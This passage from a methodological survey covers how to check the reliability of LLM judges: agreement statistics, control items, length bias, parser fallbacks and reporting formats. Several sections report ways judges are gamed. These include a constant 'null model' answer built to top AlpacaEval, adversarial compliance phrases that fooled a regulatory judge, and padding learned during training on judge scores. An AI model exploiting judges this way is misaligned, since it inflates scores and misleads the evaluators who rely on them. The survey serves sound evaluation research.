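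This can happen because the formula gives the same score whether the judges are all right or all wrong. Suppose a request has ten answers, two of them harmful, and all four judges flag all ten. Concordance is 1, but accuracy is 20%. Agreement is a useful sign of correctness only if judges are right more often than wrong on that kind of item and do not share most of their errors. Here they were barely better than chance and made many of their errors on the same items. Three of the four judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time when the other three judges were all wrong.

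### What agreement does show

Disagreement between judges can reveal errors without any gold labels. If two judges give different pass/fail verdicts on 30% of items, one of them must be wrong on each of those items, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because two judges that always agree could both be wrong on every item.

Low agreement is a reason to reread the disputed items, because the rubric may be vague or the result may depend on one judge.

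Checking only disputed items is not enough, because errors that most judges share can stay hidden from any check based on disagreement (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) recommends comparing the kappa between judges with the kappa between judges and gold labels. If judges agree with each other much more than with the labels, they probably share errors, or the labels are poor.

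Averaging several judges can also make scores more repeatable. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a benchmark of AI systems that hold video conversations. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored up to 220 clips on three dimensions, using a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows reliability as an intraclass correlation, this time of the scores themselves.

| Dimension | One judge | Average of three |
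|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Conversational flow | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Use of visual cues | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The second column follows from the first by the Spearman-Brown formula from educational testing:

reliability of the average = K × R / (1 + (K − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of one judge. For visual cues, this is 3 × 0.50 / 2, or 0.75. Averaging partly cancels each judge's individual quirks, but not a bias that all three share.

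Like other reliability coefficients, these figures depend on the material being judged. Half of the clips were real human responses and half were random baselines, which are much easier to tell apart than responses from two good AI systems. The figures also apply only to scores produced by the same procedure. Mazumdar and colleagues say in their main text that GPT-4o does the scoring, and a score from GPT-4o alone has the reliability of one judge, not three.

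An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad answers can require a unanimous pass. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tried every combination of six judges on 492 database queries, which they ran to check for correctness. Some single judges accepted nearly all of the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones. The choice of judges mattered as well as the number, so an evaluator has to measure the particular panel's error rates, preferably on answers from the system the panel will grade.

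## Control items with known answers

Several judges may agree that an answer is good because it is good, or because they all give higher scores to long, confident-sounding answers. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a high score means high quality until they have checked what the judges reward. They can check this with control items, which are answers built so that the correct verdict, or the correct change in verdict, is known in advance.

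*A Judge Should Know What Changed* gives two conditions for a valid judge: stability under surface edits and sensitivity to changes in quality. A set of controls has to test both. A judge that passes everything meets the first condition perfectly, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit meets the second. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two success rates gives each of them 50%, so evaluators should report the rates separately.

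The same study measured both rates for seven judges that assessed whether claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers set the cutoffs so that at least 90% of verdicts survived surface edits, meaning changes to format, tone or word order. At those cutoffs, surface edits altered 5.5% of verdicts on average, while edits that made a claim overreach altered only 31.9%. A test with surface edits alone would not have shown that the judges missed most of the overreaching edits. The judges missed changes in certainty more often than changes in scope. Deleting a hedge altered only 21.0% of verdicts, while strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", altered 44.5%.

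### Four kinds of control

Suppose a contract requires 60 days' notice and the judge grades summaries of it.

| Control | Example | Rate to report | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that preserves meaning | "The notice period is 60 days" becomes "60 days' notice is required" | False-change rate: share of edits that change the verdict | 0% |
| Edit that introduces an error | 60 days becomes 30 days | Detection rate: share of passing answers that fail after the edit | 100% |
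| Padded or confident wrong answer | A summary gives 30 days, then adds general remarks about contracts or insists that it is certain | Deception rate: share of these answers that pass | 0% |
| Empty or irrelevant answer | A blank file or a cake recipe | Null pass rate: share of these answers that pass | 0% |

The detection rate covers only answers the judge passed before the edit, because otherwise a judge that fails everything would score 100%. If a judge passes 80 of 100 correct summaries and then fails 60 of those 80 once they contain an error, its detection rate is 75%.

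The deception rate should be compared with the pass rate for the same wrong answers without padding. If the judge passes 35% of padded wrong answers and 10% of plain ones, the deception rate is 35%, but padding accounts for only 25 percentage points. The false-change rate should similarly be compared with repeated runs on unchanged answers.

When the judge compares two answers, one control is to swap their order, which preserves meaning. Another is to show the judge the same answer twice, for which the correct verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows why evaluators should report results for ordinary and blank answers separately. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but picked a winner in all 80 calls with two blank answers. Pooling these results gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which describes neither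 case. The 80 calls used only two different prompts, so they show that blank input can cause a problem but not how common the problem is.

A judge that always declares a tie would pass a control that pairs identical answers, so passing it does not show that a judge is useful. On 102 questions from the public benchmark RewardBench 2, two Qwen judges never picked a winner between identical answers, with either a neutral or a strict prompt. But when the two answers differed, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better one 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and 59% with the strict one.

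Evaluators can also put controls in the same prompt as the item they want to study. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), the judge saw three versions of a passage: one with a subtle change in meaning, one that differed only in its heading and one that denied the original. The researchers treated a comparison as complete only if the judge accepted at least 90% of the heading changes and at most 5% of the denials.

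### The Judge Reliability Harness

Building controls by hand is slow, so the research organization RAND released a tool in February 2026 that automates much of the work. The tool, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), starts with answers from an existing benchmark. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer, Gemini 3 Pro checked that the rewrite had the intended label, and a person could accept, edit or reject the result.

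RAND's *Reliability Tests* lists the edits. Some add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, while others paraphrase, lengthen or shorten an answer without changing its facts. A "label flip" rewrites an answer to contradict the original, so the correct verdict changes. For graded scales, the tool writes new answers meant to earn each grade and tries again if the checker finds that an answer missed its intended grade. For AI agents, it edits the record of a task to show the agent breaking or following the rubric's rules.

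Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security and public safety, HarmBench covers harmful requests, PERSUADE consists of student essays graded from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks for agents. On AgentHarm, they used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet, whose grades often contradicted its explanations. The table shows the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label on the first three benchmarks.

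| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged answers, repeated | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Extra blank lines | 72.5% | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Extra spaces | 82.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 80.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

No judge was best on every benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on FORTRESS and HarmBench and tied with GPT-4o on AgentHarm, while Gemini narrowly led on PERSUADE. Opus and Gemini both had an overall accuracy of 81% on AgentHarm, but they made different errors. Opus missed 5 of 16 planted violations and wrongly failed 1 of 16 transcripts that followed the rules, while Gemini missed 2 violations and wrongly failed 4 transcripts.

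Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes hurt the judges' performance more than wording changes do. Their table only weakly supports this. A judge passes a test by matching the expected label, so it fails if it gives the same wrong verdict before and after someone adds blank lines. Results on changed answers should therefore be compared with results on unchanged ones. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the label on 37.5% of unchanged essays and an average of 42.5% of reformatted ones, which gives no sign that formatting did harm. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt performance more than formatting did. Only HarmBench fits the conclusion, with a drop of about 13 points from formatting and none from paraphrasing.

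The PERSUADE scores are low partly because only exact matches count. On the essays written for particular grades, the judges' average errors were only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

The samples are also small. The researchers report using ten items per test on these three benchmarks, although HarmBench's percentages imply 15. If a judge gets seven of ten right, its true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. The experiments show how the tool works, but they are too small to rank the four judges.

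### A judge misled on one principle

Averages can also hide a judge's weakness on one part of its task. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested judges on invented cryptoasset promotions. The judges decided whether each one complied with one of two principles of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. One principle requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading, and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers.

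The benchmark has 168 promotions and measures a judge's accuracy, robustness to paraphrasing, robustness to adversarial edits, and calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Thirty of the promotions are paraphrases, and 28 are adversarial versions containing phrases that point towards the wrong verdict, such as compliance language in a promotion that breaks the rules. The deception rate is the share of adversarial versions on which the judge gives the wrong verdict. The table shows the results for the main judge, gpt-oss-120b.

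| Principle | Accuracy on ordinary promotions | Accuracy on adversarial versions | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, clear and not misleading | 96% | 92% | 8% |
| Consumer Duty | 74% | 27% | 73% |
| Both | 85% | 57% | 43% |

The pooled figures describe neither principle, so Sarkar recommends reporting a deception rate for each one.

According to Sarkar, the judge accepted the Consumer Duty phrases as evidence because they were short factual assurances about customers, while the phrases for the other principle were less persuasive because they were general claims about fairness. Three simpler methods based on text similarity did better on the adversarial Consumer Duty promotions, at 67%, but they resisted the added phrases because they could barely assess the promotions, and were right on only 50% of ordinary ones.

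The size of the effect is uncertain. The percentages imply that the judge got four of 15 adversarial promotions right for the Consumer Duty. Sarkar was the only person to assign labels, and gpt-oss-120b also wrote the promotions. An assurance about customers may sometimes change whether a promotion complies, in which case the judge was right to react to it.

To rule out a problem with the material, Sarkar ran a second judge, Kimi K2.6. Its kappa with the first judge was only 0.16 on the adversarial Consumer Duty promotions, compared with 0.57 on the adversarial versions for the other principle. This shows only that the two judges rated the promotions differently, not, as Sarkar concludes, that the fault lies with the model. Ambiguous promotions could produce the same result. Having several outside experts label the 28 adversarial versions would help determine whether the model or the material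 is at fault.

### Constant answers on leaderboards

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024) reports the best-known case of LLM judges rewarding irrelevant answers. It tested a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every request. With an answer crafted to exploit the judge, the null model had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers did not need access to the benchmarks' questions to craft the answer. A judge that correctly fails a blank answer could still be manipulated this way.

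Benchmark designers had already tried to make their rankings harder to game. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the lengths of the answers, then estimates the preference if both answers were equally long. Arena similarly corrects its ranking by human votes for length and formatting, which moved GPT-4o-mini down and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up. Neither correction checks whether an answer addresses the question, and the null model's 86.5% win rate was already length-controlled.

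AlpacaEval's clearest response was to publish the failure. On October 23, 2024, its maintainers accepted *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), in which the null model's creators added their result to the leaderboard data. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the official leaderboard was last updated that December, still has the null model at the top of its data, and still uses results from a GPT-4 Turbo judge. Readers can now see that the score can be manipulated, but publishing the result does not correct the other scores on the leaderboard.

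### Why measurements of length bias disagree

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. The evidence for it has changed, partly because judges have changed and partly because researchers measure different things. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes work from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 favored the longer of two answers of comparable quality. In *Reliability without Validity*, length bias was at most 0.0103 for all 21 judges. But Yang and colleagues found values from 0.547 for their weakest Qwen3 judge to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

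These numbers are not on the same scale. In their study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues correlated the verdict with the difference in length between two existing answers. Those answers also differ in quality, so even a fair judge will show a positive correlation if the better answers tend to be longer. Yang and colleagues instead added the same innocuous text to answers. This makes an answer longer but no better, so a judge that rewards it is making a mistake.

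The near-zero correlations are surprising even for judges without any length bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, simple predictors given only the surface form of MT-Bench's answers reproduced 67% of the human votes. If length helped make those votes predictable, judges that usually agree with people should also somewhat favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which may explain the result. If their calculation did not reverse the length difference when the answers swapped places, the two orders would cancel out and any judge would appear unbiased. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their prompt and definition.

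The older evidence also needs a human comparison. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), GPT-4 judged concise and detailed answers to AlpacaEval's questions against the benchmark's standard answers.

| Answers | Win rate from people | Win rate from GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

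GPT-4 favored the detailed answers by 50 points, and people favored them by 51. The length correction reduced GPT-4's gap to 19 points and moved its win rates further from people's. The correction estimates what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long, which is useful for detecting padding but can penalize detail that readers want.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tries to separate length from quality. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner. After the researchers made the summaries follow a word limit, the longer one won 57%. The average length difference between winner and loser also fell from about 13 words to one, so most of the remaining preference probably reflects content.

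*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses gold labels instead:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is correct − accuracy when the shorter answer is correct

A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

Testing a judge with two opposite edits can be more informative than testing it with one. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026) added filler to some answers and cut content from others. The judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one at least 88% of the time, but a judge that simply favors longer answers would do the same. Filler adds length without content, so it distinguishes a preference for length from a preference for completeness. Three judges favored the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while a Claude judge slightly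 penalized them, at −0.12. Length bias therefore persists in some judges, and an evaluator needs to measure it for the particular judge and task.

### When the control is wrong

Padding an answer without changing its meaning is hard. For *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, three people checked 190 edits that were supposed to leave a claim's meaning alone. Of the 98 edits to format, tone or word order, 96 passed, but none of the 92 that lengthened the text did, because the annotators agreed too little on whether those edits changed the claim. Some of the filler asserted that a finding was common or well known, which the evidence did not support. A judge that changed its verdict because of that filler would have looked biased, even though the difference was real. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids adding new claims by repeating sentences already in the answer.

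Automatic tests can raise many false alarms for similar reasons. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, checking whether their outputs changed as expected after an edit. People then reviewed 937 apparent failures and found that only about 62% were real. The tests covered general language tasks, but controls for judges can have the same problem. In the RAND study, the low score on FORTRESS's label flips could mean that the judges missed reversed answers or that some rewrites did not fully reverse them. Human reviewers accepted those rewrites without changes but had to revise 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts with planted violations, mainly because of safety guardrails in the editing model.

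The correct response to an edit also depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that formatting may be irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but matter for whether it looks professional. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision and can raise one for coverage. Their tool, SANE, therefore designs new edits for each criterion and checks three things:

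1. The type of edit and the expected change in score fit the criterion.
2. The new text actually contains the intended edit.
3. The expected change in score applies to this particular answer.

All three have to hold. If 90% of controls pass each check among those that passed the previous ones, only 73% are valid.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the older Judge Reliability Harness by using each to rank 11 judges on faithfulness. SANE's ranking correlated at 0.85 with the judges' performance on human-labeled data, while the harness's correlated at 0.10. The comparison covered only one criterion and left out the human review that the harness supports. Still, it suggests the choice of controls can determine which judge looks best.

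Even valid controls can be unnatural. Real answers rarely have spaces scattered through their sentences, and a number changed at random may be easier to spot than a plausible mistake. A high detection rate on obvious errors is weak evidence that a judge will catch subtle ones, so evaluators should also build controls from mistakes that the tested systems have actually made. Some test sets also contain accidental clues to the correct answer. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers so that judges couldn't succeed by picking the longer one. As a result, always picking the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs, which is better than guessing.

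A set of controls can reveal only the weaknesses it tests for. A judge that doesn't reward padding may still accept false citations. As with the adversarial safety tests in the previous section, a judge that does well on familiar material may also fail on answers from a system that searches for its weaknesses.

Developers can also train judges on public controls, either deliberately or by including them in web text. Usami and colleagues could not rule out that their judges had been trained on RewardBench 2. The systems being judged can also adapt to public tests. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed a claim that training on the company's data could improve a model's performance on Chatbot Arena by 112%, saying that the gain was measured on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge instead of human votes. Such a gain may include real improvement, but a fixed public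 test cannot show how much. Evaluators can keep some controls private and replace them regularly, but outsiders then cannot check whether those controls are valid.

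## What to report beside the score

Most of the diagnostics so far test the judge's verdicts. Evaluators also need to report how they obtained those verdicts, because the code that collects them can change a score.

### A debate without parser logs

Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate the comparisons in LLMBar for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. It rose by only 0.5 to 5.0 points when the two judges came from the same family or were both top judges.

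The weaker judge may have been persuaded by the arguments, or it may have copied the stronger judge's verdict. The parser could also have produced some of the gain. When the parser failed on a first-round reply, the code recorded a vote for answer A. When it failed in a later round, the code kept the previous verdict. Suppose the parser fails on a judge's first reply for 40 of 100 items. If A is correct on half of those items, 20 of the recorded votes will be right by luck. If the parser then reads the judge's next replies on those items and 36 are right, measured accuracy rises by 16 points even if the judge never changed its verdict.

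The researchers had saved the verdicts but not the replies or a record of parse failures, so they could not tell these explanations apart without rerunning the experiment. Even if the gain was real, the debate may have been unnecessary. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy together, a gain of 24.3 points, but GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%.

### Parse rates and fallback rules

A fallback rule determines what happens to a reply the parser cannot read. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) changed only this rule and kept the models' outputs the same. On 1,670 two-choice questions, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% when the parser forced unreadable answers into one of the two options, and 52.2% when it treated them as abstentions. This parser read the tested models' answers, but an LLM judge's replies go through the same kind of code.

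A rule that assigns a default score to unreadable replies can make a broken judge look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically revised a judge's prompt and replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The parser could not read the resulting replies and silently scored every dimension 3. Because people's scores were closer to 3 than to the original judge's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

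The share of replies the parser can read can also depend on the prompt. When Usami and colleagues tested a Devstral judge, their parser rejected 188 of 306 replies to a neutral prompt but 23 of 306 to a strict one. The judge had wrapped its verdicts in Markdown that the parser did not accept, so these failures don't measure its judgment.

When some of a judge's verdicts are unreadable, evaluators can report a range instead of choosing one rule for counting them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdict after a rewrite of the safety policy. Gemini Flash changed its verdict in 7.6% of pairs with two readable verdicts. The rate rises to 26.6% if every other pair counts as a change, and the true rate can't be higher than that.

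Saving the raw replies makes parser errors quick to fix. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the parser searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT". It counted 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers, although the researchers had seen the model get questions wrong. They had kept the transcripts, so they could correct the parser and regrade the transcripts in minutes, with about 1,000 judge calls.

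The parser returned a verdict every time, so this bug would not have lowered the parse rate. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges can also return valid JSON with nothing in it, which a parse rate can miss too. Evaluators should check how often each verdict appears and read some of the replies themselves.

### When the first token is not the verdict

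Some evaluators read the verdict from the probabilities the judge assigns to its first token, instead of letting it write a reply. They take the more likely of two labels, such as "X" and "Y". This always gives a verdict, even if the judge would have written something else.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested reading the verdict from the first token on five small open-weight judges. Although the prompt asked for exactly one character, three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. On 924 such pairs, swapping the answers reversed the first-token verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges could write a full reply. Nearly all of the first-token reversals came from choosing the first slot both times.

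For Qwen3-8B, reading the first token raised the flip rate on JudgeBench from 51% to 73%. Accuracy barely changed in most tests, because the judges were close to guessing on the affected pairs with either method. A check against gold labels could therefore miss this increase in flips.

The share of pairs on which a judge starts with a verdict also varied with the labels and the questions. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, it was 51% with the labels X and Y and 68% with 1 and 2. On LLMBar, it was 100% with X and Y. Evaluators cannot rely on a rate from another study, but measuring their own requires no human annotation and little computation. They should report it with the labels they used and how they read the verdict.

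The verdict in a judge's first token may not be final. Some of the five judges tested started with one letter and then argued for the other, on up to 5.5% of the pairs checked. Only the Qwen3 models had enough affected pairs to analyze. All five judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the problem in larger judges is unknown.

### Limiting the judge's share of the score

Evaluators can also make a score less dependent on the judge by giving the judge less to decide. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, takes this approach from wargames, in which a referee decides whether each player's move succeeds. Code scores whatever it can check, such as whether an agent made a required tool call, and the judge scores the rest. If both parts run from 0 to 100 and the judge's part has weight w, the total is

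score = (1 − w) × checked part + w × judged part

When w is 0.15, replacing the judge can change a system's score by at most 15 points. Much smaller changes can still reverse a close ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Checked part | Old judge | Total | New judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 70 | 78.5 | 66 | 77.9 |
| System B | 79 | 71 | 77.8 | 75 | 78.4 |

Neither total changes by more than 0.6 points, but B overtakes A. If all systems had the same score on the checked part, the judge's score would determine the entire ranking despite its 15% weight. The limit also doesn't apply to a pass mark, where a small change can turn a pass into a fail. Reducing the judge's weight may also leave out what matters, because code can check whether an agent sent an email but not whether the email was tactful.

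Epstein also recommends counting how many rulings each conclusion rests on. In a test with 378 moves from nine games, a panel of four judges changed 40 outcomes compared with a fixed rulebook. The number of successes rose by only eight, because 24 moves became successes and 16 stopped being successes. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed in all four setups Epstein reran. For a finding based on 190 rulings, that number changed in only one setup, by one game. There was no correct outcome for any move, so the test measures how much the rulings vary, not how accurate they are.

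### Five reporting formats

Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting on LLM judges. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, ask the broadest set of questions, while the other four formats below focus on particular records or measurements. Further proposals include the validation protocol in *Reliability without Validity* and a checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

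| Format | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal audit trail (Yang and colleagues) | Number of readable items, tie and fallback rules, raw replies from debates, tests of position and length bias, error correlation, significance tests | The rubric and agreement with people |
| Agreement checklist (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Type of verdict, confusion matrix, kappa, treatment of abstentions, coverage, method of combining verdicts | The prompt, the judge's version, repeat runs |
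| LLJ Cards (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Answers to 45 questions on purpose, criteria, model, prompt, validation and possible harms | Specific statistics, including a parse rate |
| Judge Datasheet (Usami and colleagues) | Preferences between equally good answers, sensitivity to known differences, effect of stricter tie instructions, valid replies | Agreement with people and performance on natural answers |
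| Adjudication statement (Epstein) | The judge's freedom to depart from the rubric, full settings, agreement between judges, the judge's share, a human audit, verdicts behind each claim, a repeat run | Separate error rates for good and bad answers, control items |

The minimal audit trail would have shown how much of the debate result came from parse failures. But an evaluator could complete it without comparing the judge with people.

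The checklist from Rao and Callison-Burch covers that comparison in detail. For example, if every answer gets the same label on a criterion, the evaluator has to list the counts and mark the correlation as not applicable instead of quietly dropping the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch assume that the human labels are reliable, but they acknowledge that this is doubtful for subjective tasks.

Of the five formats, only LLJ Cards include a question about whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all. They also include questions about who will use the results and what harm an error could cause. Their weakness is that the questions are open-ended, so an evaluator can answer "Have you tested your LLJ for reliability?" with one favorable number.

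The Judge Datasheet, which Usami and colleagues published in June 2026, uses answers with zero to five required elements. Each better answer includes everything in the worse one, so the correct verdict is known without human labels. When two answers contained the same elements, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B both still picked a winner at least 99% of the time. Llama chose the same position in both orders for 97% of pairs. Qwen did so for 53%, but for another 45% it chose the same answer both times. Averaging over both orders would cancel most of Llama's false preferences, but not Qwen's preference for certain wordings.

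A stricter tie instruction made Qwen2.5-32B choose the better answer less often, as on RewardBench 2. The instruction reduced false preferences from 26% to zero, but the judge then called a tie in half of the pairs where one answer had an extra element. The datasheet's results come from artificial checklist answers, so they may not carry over to ordinary ones.

Epstein's adjudication statement starts with how much freedom the judge has, because this affected repeatability. Judges that could only adjust the rulebook's number changed 3% to 6% of outcomes on a rerun, while judges that set the number themselves changed 14% to 16%. Epstein is too optimistic in saying that evaluators can complete everything except the repeat run from existing records, since a human audit requires people and an evaluator with one judge needs a second to measure agreement. Epstein's own statement lists no human audit,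 and Epstein acknowledges that the exact model versions and temperatures are missing.

### A specimen report

The example below combines lines from several formats. In this invented benchmark, systems A and B both answer the same 500 customer support requests, and a judge from a third developer passes or fails each answer. People label a random sample of 150 answers from each system.

| Line | Result | What it needs |
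|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | A passes 78.0% and B 74.0%, a lead of 4.0 ± 3.7 points | Free |
| 2. Judge | Model version, dates, settings, prompt and rubric are in the public log | Free |
| 3. Parsing | 991 of 1,000 replies readable; the other nine (two for A, seven for B) count as fails | Free |
| 4. Setups tried | Two judges with four prompts each, on 60 other requests; A led in six of eight setups | Free |
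| 5. Verdicts behind the lead | Only A passes on 55 requests and only B on 35, so changing 20 verdicts could erase the lead | Free |
| 6. Agreement with people | Judge passes 211 of 226 good answers and fails 57 of 74 bad ones; kappa 0.71 | Human labels |
| 7. Corrected lead | 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to +9 | Human labels |
| 8. Repeat run | 6 of 200 verdicts change | Extra judge runs |
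| 9. Outside judge | A judge from a fourth developer gives A a lead of 1.2 points | Extra judge runs |
| 10. Control items | 52 of 60 passing answers fail after an added error; 14 of 60 wrong answers pass with padding and 6 without | Extra judge runs and human checks of the edits |

"Free" means the evaluator needs no new labels or judge runs, provided the team saved its records. The first line alone suggests a small but statistically significant lead for A. The third shows that a quarter of this lead depends on the fallback rule, because counting the nine unreadable replies as passes would reduce the lead to 3.0 points. After correction with human labels, the lead is too uncertain to show which system is better. A benchmark that scores several dimensions would need lines 6 and 7 for each one.

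### Cost, attention and selective reporting

The full specimen requires 300 human labels and 1,380 judge calls on top of the 1,000 used for the original score. At five minutes per label, the labeling would take 25 hours. Regrading 200 answers with the outside judge, instead of all 1,000, would save 800 calls.

The minimal audit trail and the agreement checklist are the best answers to the objection about cost. An evaluator can save much of the audit trail automatically, although its bias tests need extra runs. The checklist needs only the confusion matrix counts, but someone has to pay for the human labels first. The Judge Datasheet avoids human labels by using constructed answers, and its main tests took 540 calls per judge. The open-source tool from Dev and colleagues can also reduce the work of building control items.

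Readers may look only at the score. Epstein's statement addresses this problem best because it is short and some of its lines directly qualify the claim, such as "the judge decides 15% of the score". Readers are more likely to skip 45 answers on LLJ Cards. None of the five papers tests whether its format leads readers to better conclusions, so evaluators should put the most important limitation next to the score. In the specimen, that would be the corrected lead and its interval. Diagnostics can also help evaluators even if nobody else reads them, as the count of zero incorrect answers did.

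Authors can also choose the diagnostics or the judge that make their system look best. Yagubyan found a kappa of 0.51 between two judges from the same company, so even that choice could affect the score. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), some judges raised their ratings and others lowered them when they could see the interaction around an answer. The paper recommends reporting every judge the researchers considered, including any they didn't use.

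Trying several setups can create a false result even without any intent to mislead. If two systems are equally good and an evaluator tries eight independent setups, the chance that at least one shows a significant lead for A is

1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 18%

Setups that grade the same answers are not independent, so the real chance would usually be lower, but still above the 2.5% for a single test.

LLJ Cards address selective reporting most directly, because teams use them to list the models, prompts and settings they tried and what each one produced. The agreement checklist makes it harder to pick the most flattering treatment of abstentions, because the evaluator has to report how many there were and how they were treated. The audit trail requires a correction for multiple tests. All three depend on authors telling the truth about what they tried.

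Fixing the plan in advance leaves researchers less room for choice. For a later study of 102 questions, Usami and colleagues chose the items, judges and analysis before making any judge calls. Publishing the raw replies would let outsiders check the parser and recalculate the results, but privacy and licensing can prevent this. Usami and colleagues did not release the Devstral judge's raw replies, so outsiders cannot confirm that Markdown formatting caused the 211 failures.

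## Deciding whether to act on a verdict

A judge can be accurate enough to rank systems but too inaccurate to choose which answer a user sees. The evidence an evaluator needs therefore depends on what people will do with the verdicts.

| Action | What the judge must get right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank systems | The average difference between systems | An interval for the lead, error rates for each system, a judge from another family |
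| Block or allow a release | Which side of the pass mark an answer falls on | Rates of wrong passes and wrong fails, human review of serious failures |
| Choose the best of several answers | The order of answers to the same prompt | Correlation within prompts, ties, gain over a random choice |
| Train on the verdicts | The order of answers and the reasons for it | The same as for choosing answers, plus control items for padding and other shortcuts |

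Judges can agree that work has improved but disagree about whether it is ready to release. All eight judges in Gibert and colleagues' slide-deck study agreed that the decks had improved, but three marked 9 or 10 of the 17 final decks ready to send, while three others marked none. The claim of improvement holds with any of these judges, but if every deck marked ready were released, whether a deck went out would depend mostly on which judge graded it.

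Nagl and colleagues point out that a judge's scores can correlate highly with human grades and still disagree with them at the pass mark if the judge is too strict by a constant amount. Safety gates need the most human checking. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), most of the judges' scores kept a stable ratio to human scores, but the safety scores diverged the most.

Training is the most demanding use of a judge's verdicts, because the system being trained learns to do whatever raises its scores. For example, if the judge gives padded answers higher scores, the system will learn to pad its answers.

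### Choosing the best of several answers

Many products generate several answers to a prompt and show the user the one that a judge scores highest. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, a level many teams would accept.

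Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement the judge delivered:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

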